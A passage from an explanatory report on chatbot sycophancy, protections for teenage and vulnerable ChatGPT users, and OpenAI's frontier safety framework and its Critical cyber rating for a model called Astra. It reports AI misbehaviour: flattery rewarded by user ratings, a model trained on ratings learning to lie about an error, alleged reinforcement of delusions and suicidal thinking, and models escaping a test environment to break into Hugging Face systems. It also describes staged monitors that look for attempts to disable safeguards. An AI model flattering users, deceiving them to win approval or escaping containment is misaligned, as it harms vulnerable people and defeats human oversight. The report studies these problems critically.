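The experiments compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one and did not include a balanced one. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people feel worse about themselves than a fair adviser would. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to construct because people often took "neutral" replies as support. The experiments also recorded only what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

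*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) came closer to the choice a developer faces. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one without special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two told to flatter, gently or strongly. In a test where a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the strongly flattering one. All four did about equally well on general knowledge when nobody pushed back.

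The researchers then had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found the accurate version less respectful. But the deliberately flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one. In a second study, 198 people used the versions to improve emails, and the results were about equally good whichever version they used.

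These results suggest that ratings push developers away from candour, but that more flattery doesn't always earn a chatbot higher ratings. HH is a counterexample, since users preferred it to less flattering alternatives. Training on ratings may have produced ways to please people that a written instruction to flatter did not. The study also doesn't show whether people disliked disagreement itself or the way the accurate version expressed it. If the problem was mostly the wording, a developer could make an accurate chatbot more popular by training it to disagree more tactfully.

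A lower rating can be misleading. People became less confident in their opinion after 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one. Losing some confidence may be unpleasant, but it is probably an improvement for someone whose opinion is weakly supported.

### What ratings of Claude reveal

Anthropic's study of rated conversations, by Sharma and colleagues, found that users tend to approve when Claude risks distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions, unless they come to regret acting on what it said. Some users adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and ended relationships or confronted people because of them, but their conversations still had above-average approval.

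This is probably because most of these users had not noticed the harm, whereas those with regrets had. The evidence is indirect, though, because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether Anthropic's training rewards the same behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that take over a user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons, then picked the best answer from larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, the share of its picks that took over the user's judgment changed little, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured such answers.

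The preference model's training was meant to make it favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Users seemed to prefer answers that let them hand over their decisions, but the model neither favoured nor discouraged these answers. A developer that wanted fewer of them would therefore have to add something to the reward.

### How much is approval to blame?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy comes from earlier in training. They studied three small models whose makers have published a copy from each training stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran three tests on each copy to measure whether it abandons correct answers under pressure, agrees with a user's opinions, and protects a user's self-image.

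Before training on preferences, models that had learned from example answers already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have afterwards. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions came later, during training on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is surprising because such training does not reward agreeing with users.

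The researchers also looked for a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanied sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly different training data produced it. Example answers and preference data produced it about equally strongly, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers. The four datasets that produced it most strongly all consisted of example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of data deserves more of the blame and users' preferences less.

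Approval may still contribute to sycophancy, for two reasons. First, larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the small models may have learned flattery that began with people's preferences. Second, the study used published datasets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas OpenAI added ratings from its own users. GG and HH were versions of the same model, so the difference between them came from what OpenAI changed in the update. Earlier training may explain why nearly every chatbot is somewhat sycophantic, but approval can still make a particular version much worse.

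### Has sycophancy fallen?

Anthropic said its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported a substantial improvement in GPT-5, according to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026). Both companies published their tests.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an outside study, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. It counted the points each model made for and against what a person was already inclined to do, and every model made more points in favour. On average, every model also agreed with people and flattered them. Sycophancy did not trend upwards over time, and agreement and flattery showed no significant trend in either direction. The test may overstate the problem because supporting someone's first idea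 is sometimes right, but any overstatement would apply equally to old and new models.

The disagreement probably comes partly from what each test measures. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that an older test, which checks for faults such as giving in when a user objects, can hardly distinguish between the best current models because they all do so well on it. The paper also tried ten prompts from a test of social flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in Anthropic's favourable comparison, accepted the user's version of events in half of the cases where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong. Ten prompts are far too few for a reliable rate, but a model can stop endorsing false statements and still go on telling people that they behaved well. The second fault is harder to measure because there is no correct answer to check against.

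Instructions can reduce both faults without retraining. Naveed and Fain's accurate version differed from the ordinary one only in its system prompt, but it validated users in 50 per cent of answers instead of 78 and accepted their framing in 20 per cent instead of 50. In *Narration-of-Thought*, a set of instructions for reasoning about ethical problems reduced Haiku's failures from half to none on the same small sample. However, Naveed and Fain found that their accurate version received lower ratings, so a developer that judges its prompts by user satisfaction would be inclined to remove the instructions that reduced these faults.

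### Using ratings without rewarding flattery

A developer that ignored ratings would also lose useful information. Even in its explanation of the failed update, OpenAI wrote that the thumbs signal is often useful and that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Users are often the first to know when code doesn't run, or when a chatbot ignores half of a question or refuses a harmless request. Users also exposed HH's problems after it had passed OpenAI's own tests.

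*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training should rely more on what people reject than on what they prefer. On this view, people cannot fully express what makes one answer better in a single choice, and the model learns to agree with the user as a substitute for quality. More comparisons would not help, because each one has the same flaw. The argument fits the evidence on praise, but it overestimates how reliable complaints are. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, users gave a thumbs-down to honest reports of an error, and that was enough to teach the model to lie.

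User ratings are more informative when the user can check the answer. If a program the model wrote crashes, a bad rating is strong evidence of a fault. If someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, a good rating mostly shows that they liked the reply. A developer could give ratings substantial weight for the first kind of request and little or none for the second, but it would need to sort requests reliably, and some conversations contain both.

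Developers can also use ratings to find problems without training on them directly. Staff, or a model they use, review answers that got a thumbs-down, decide whether something went wrong, and write a test or a better example answer. Anthropic's Claude Code team does something similar with complaints. The developer still decides what counts as a good answer, but this is slower than adding a reward signal and depends on reviewers being less easily swayed by flattery than users.

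If a developer does train on approval, it can keep high approval from making up for low quality. In the earlier example, it could discard any answer that scored more than 0.1 below the best one for quality, then choose among the rest by approval. The flattering answer, at 0.6 against 0.8, would be discarded however much users liked it. This works only if the quality score is not biased towards flattery, and reward models trained on people's choices often are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes limiting sycophancy more directly, by changing the training so that the model cannot end up agreeing with users more than it did before but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. That prevents an increase but leaves any sycophancy the model already had, which according to Yang and colleagues may be most of it. Removing that would mean choosing better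 example answers earlier in training.

When users give a rating also matters, because the regret that Sharma and colleagues found came only after people had acted on Claude's words. A developer could ask some users a week later whether the advice had turned out well. Few would probably reply, and some would still hold a false belief that the chatbot had encouraged, but those who replied would have seen some of the consequences.

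A developer needs to check its training conversations for flattery, whatever it rewards. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers from those conversations, because general tests missed behaviour that their models showed only to certain users. For a product like ChatGPT, that would mean checking separately how the model treats people who seem lonely, very trusting or convinced of something strange, even if they are a small share of users and rate it very highly.

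## How do developers handle young, vulnerable and emotionally attached users?

Some lonely, very trusting or delusional users are strongly attached to a product that may be harming them, and some teenagers tell the developer that they are adults. Giving these users what they ask for may not protect them. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT, because OpenAI has had to make several decisions about such users in public.

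### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering April update, from ChatGPT. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) later said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a newer model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI used this feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people choose a "Friendly" style or adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each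 day.

That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it. If one user in 15 paid for ChatGPT (an invented share), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 1.5 per cent of those with the option. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them. In February, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people making their own replacements. They could do so because GPT-4o stayed in the API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). Home-made versions don't automatically include the protections that OpenAI builds into the ChatGPT app, such as reminders to take a break.

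OpenAI compromised by keeping the warmth and reducing the flattery. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues somewhat support this, since flattering replies distorted people's judgment about equally whether their tone was warm or neutral. But the experiments tested single disputes and short conversations, while attachment to a chatbot builds up over months.

### What a month of conversation does

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better evidence on longer use. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to chat by text, with a neutral chatbot voice or with a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional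 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

At first, voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Developers might therefore not reduce dependence by discouraging personal conversations.

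The heaviest users had the worst outcomes, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier overall. The researchers cite earlier studies that found short-term chatbot use can reduce loneliness.

OpenAI and MIT's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, which found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group of users.

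### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people show signs of crisis or unusual attachment in a given week. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates. The last column applies the 2025 rates to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 2026, although the rates may have changed.

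| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 per cent | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 per cent | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 per cent | 1.8 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. Suppose that 7 of 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 6 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag about 16 people, 10 of them by mistake. A developer that counted every flag would more than double the true rate. (The classifier's error rates here are invented.)

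OpenAI published the estimates along with an update to GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's responses and advising on guides to good and bad behaviour, which OpenAI used in training. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65 to 80 per cent. Clinicians separately compared answers in difficult conversations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so part of the remaining failure rate depends on who is judging.

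The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released in August did poorly on the same tests. It behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27 per cent of difficult mental-health conversations and about half of those involving emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The October version did so in 93 and 98 per cent. OpenAI chose examples that were likely to cause failures, so these figures don't measure how the models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

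OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations. Some warning signs are also spread over several chats, so a question that looks harmless today may mean something different if the user talked about suicide last week. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes on such signs that a model writes and ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm risks across several conversations improved by 39 per cent. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50 to 70 per cent or from 70 to 97.

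OpenAI also has people review some of the most disturbing conversations. The team is tiny and cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

### Guessing a user's age

A 13-year-old can enter a false date of birth. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model's signals include the user's stated age, the account's age, when and how the person uses it, and what they talk about. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies its teen protections. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through an outside identity service.

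The developer has to decide how sure the model must be. Suppose that a million people say they are adults, but 50,000 of them are under 18. With a cautious setting, the model catches 90 per cent of the teenagers and misclassifies 10 per cent of the adults. It misses only 5,000 teenagers but restricts 95,000 adults. With a more permissive setting, it catches 60 per cent of the teenagers and misclassifies 2 per cent of the adults. Now it restricts only 19,000 adults, but 20,000 teenagers use the adult version. (All these figures are invented.)

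The two errors differ in their effects as well as their number. An adult misclassified as a minor loses access to some content or has to give identity information to another company. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* reports complaints from adults in this position. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets neither the stricter content rules nor the parental alerts, and may not know that these protections are missing.

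OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would give users the under-18 version of ChatGPT when in doubt about their age. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for children, tested this with several accounts registered as belonging to 19-year-olds. Its testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning puberty, lockers and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched to the under-18 version, even when a tester gave an age of 13 and ChatGPT repeated it in its answer. A few week-old accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI's age-prediction model may need a longer history, but a direct statement of age is about as strong a signal as the model could get.

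### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It runs on the same underlying models as the adult product, but with different settings, prompts, classifiers and features. The release was global, though OpenAI did not expect to reach all eligible accounts in Australia until 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

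OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tools that encourage students to work through a problem before seeing the answer. Parents who link their account to their child's can block use at certain hours and receive alerts in some dangerous situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Research on Replika, a companion chatbot, suggests why the last rule matters. Its most dependent users often believed that the chatbot had needs of its own that they had to meet.

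Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

| Share of replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33 per cent | 23 per cent |
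| Gave any crisis resource | 77 per cent | 74 per cent |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88 per cent | 78 per cent |

Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT still refused romantic and sexual roleplay. But almost all the earlier replies to these prompts had contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was safe, and after the launch only 13 per cent did. Replies also became about half as long. OpenAI may have intended this to make them easier to read, but they used harder words.

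The new version was no better at discouraging attachment. When a user said friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same reply it gave in July. When a teenager had not switched on the tutoring feature, ChatGPT usually suggested it but still completed the homework assignment in all 80 trials, up from about 80 per cent before the launch.

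The most serious finding concerned parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour each, and no linked parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That may explain the missing alerts on some accounts, but others had been linked for longer. An account the testers had used for weeks after the launch produced two alerts, each within an hour. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. The test had too few accounts to establish that, but it did show that parents can't count on an alert after every explicit disclosure.

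ChatGPT also kept asking for feedback during these conversations. It interrupted one about hearing voices to ask which of two answers the user preferred, and another about disordered eating to ask for an App Store rating. A user's choice in that state is poor evidence for the developer, and the request distracts someone who may need help.

Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused every difference in the before-and-after comparison. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use at about the time these results appeared, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

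### Limits on AI characters

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or famous characters, went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, although they could still use characters to make things such as stories and videos. Six months earlier, Common Sense Media had recommended in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 use Character.AI, Replika or similar companions.

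Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters across its apps until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, its general assistant. Both companies said they would estimate users' ages as well as ask for them, so both can make the errors described above.

Character.AI's rule removes the kind of conversation most likely to create attachment, which is also the feature that many teenagers came for. Meta's rule still allows teenagers to have open-ended conversations, but not with a character. That may reduce romantic attachment, but it doesn't help a teenager who confides in the assistant about an illness. Common Sense Media (2025) found that none of Meta AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reliably recognised common mental-health conditions, though they responded better to explicit talk of suicide.

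### The sexual-content mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He told critics of the plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He compared the proposal to age ratings for films.

OpenAI missed the December date for ChatGPT's adult mode and then a second one in early 2026. In March it said it had more important upgrades to work on and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected (summarised in The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI said it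 wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026).

These reasons are compatible, and the adult-content mode also depended on age prediction. If the system mistook a teenager for an adult, that teenager would have had access to sexual conversations as well as the ordinary adult version. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode still had no launch date, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had released it by early December.

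### Lawsuits over harm to users

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

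In February 2026, California's courts combined the early stages of this and 11 other cases before one judge in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases concern GPT-4o, the model that users had asked OpenAI to restore. By August the cases were being organised, and the judge had approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

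In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits that it expects to join the San Francisco cases. The father of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, alleges that ChatGPT convinced his son over three months that life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT manipulated them for months and caused them to develop psychosis.

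Two cases in federal courts concern harm to people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A judge let that suit continue alongside a related state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

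None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death or an illness. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. OpenAI is a defendant, but a complaint does give one side's selection from what may be thousands of messages. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers, so those cases will not produce findings either. Several state governments are also investigating OpenAI and had sent it a subpoena over users' safety by June, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

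### Adults' freedom and protective defaults

OpenAI describes its principle as "treating adults like adults". Adults are free to read erotic novels and keep unwise friendships, and a chatbot that lectures them about either is irritating and sometimes useless. OpenAI estimates that more than 99 per cent of weekly users showed none of the signs it looked for, which supports part of this argument, because a restriction on everyone would mostly affect people who didn't need it.

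But adults can also suffer delusions or despair, and several of the lawsuits concern adults. People in trouble may also be unable to judge the product well. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs. Protests over GPT-4o are good evidence that its users wanted it, but not that it was good for them. The four-week trial can't settle that question, and OpenAI said in March that it still needed to study attachment.

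How much a protection burdens other users depends on its form. Age checks burden many adults who are in no danger. Safety summaries are meant to affect only conversations with serious warning signs, and in OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they seemed to need support. This would let people decide while they are well how much help they want later, though it could not help anyone who never sets it up.

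## Which capabilities can hold up or change a release?

Age checks and crisis safeguards respond mostly to harm that developers have already seen in their products. Developers also write rules in advance for a few dangers that would be far worse and have not yet happened, such as an epidemic started with an AI model's help. They publish these rules in a frontier safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards each one requires. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said its new model, Astra, had reached the highest cyberattack threshold in its framework, and it released the model two days later.

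### How a framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), first published in December 2023, lists three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. In the last, models speed up AI research so much that people may fail to keep up with the risks. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability behind the danger. The harm must be immediate or irreversible, and people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021.

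Most harms that users complain about are not on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in the framework's second version and now handles persuasion through its Model Spec and usage policies. Flattery is not on the list either, so nobody had a reason under the framework to stop the ChatGPT update that OpenAI began releasing nine days after that version came out.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

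Staff run automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and they set a warning score for each test in advance. To see what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If it has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

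Astra's biology results show how much judgment this takes. One test has 60 questions about laboratory problems that usually only people with hands-on experience can answer. The warning score is 80 per cent, and Astra scored 63. But its safety training had led it to decline to answer many questions fully, so the score may have understated its knowledge. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90. With this adjustment, Astra exceeded the warning score on three of four such tests. OpenAI treated its biological capability as High, though it thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative.

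### Where developers draw the line on cyberattack

OpenAI's cyber definitions depend on two terms. A hardened system has strong protections, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| The model can | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | "Identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without a person's help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
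| Rule for release | Safeguards against misuse come first | The same, at a higher standard |
| Rule for internal use | Large-scale use requires safeguards against the model acting on its own | Safeguards apply whatever the plans for release |
| Rule for training | Security controls | OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

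OpenAI wrote its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The highest of its three cyber tiers uses the same test as the Critical threshold. The framework counts much smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. But it mainly covers released models, and extends to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. The rule about halting development appears in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach.

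Google DeepMind and Anthropic treated cyber capabilities differently in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one cyber threshold, which a model reached if it helped with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company then had to review the case for the model's safety before public release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had no formal cyber threshold. The company committed to testing, before or after release, whether models could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but the policy did not link any result to a required safeguard. Both companies revise these documents, so the rules in force in December 2026 may differ.

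Frontier AI developers commonly promise to halt development if a worrying ability appears before they can put protections in place, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR also cautions that each policy is distinct. For example, a developer could make a general promise to stop but have no cyber threshold, so a cyber result would never trigger the promise.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra down

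In July 2026, OpenAI said that models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Astra was not involved in the incident.

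OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them.

New test results for Astra then arrived in early August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*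 (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety concerns.

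The threshold may not have caused the two-week pause. Fortune points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a Critical model. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure the training systems, so the company might have paused even if Astra had been less capable at hacking. The threshold more clearly explains the extra controls on Astra from 7 August and the delay to parts of its development and release.

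OpenAI also never stopped all work on Astra. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and the company restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it publicly confirmed the Critical rating. This is consistent with the framework if OpenAI had by then specified which safeguards a Critical model needs. But the *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 contains no such standard, so outsiders have to infer one from what OpenAI says it did.

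Anthropic said that it had no need to slow down because its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The same article cites an Axios report that every major AI lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents, so Anthropic would need to show that its guardrails had become more reliable since its own incidents.

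### What monitoring costs

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored its riskiest training runs and its employees' use of frontier models, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors any use of tools.

The system works in stages to save computing power. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger models, which check the reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

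OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If a training run needed, say, 10,000 chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring would need about 2,000 more. The overhead varies a lot between types of work, and it is a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing because the company does not monitor everything. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for monitoring. Customers may still notice it indirectly, since those chips cannot also serve ChatGPT or train the next model. OpenAI gives no figure for the other costs, though it says that securing its research systems was very expensive and delayed its research.

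### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, gives final ratings of Critical for cyberattack, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

Public benchmarks were not enough to determine Astra's cyber rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but its training data probably included some of these flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

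OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

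Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found severe, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, OpenAI could probably have argued for a High rating, but it chose Critical, which brought more delay and expense.

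### The safeguards that allowed release

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, the safeguards had to address malicious users and harmful actions nobody had asked for.

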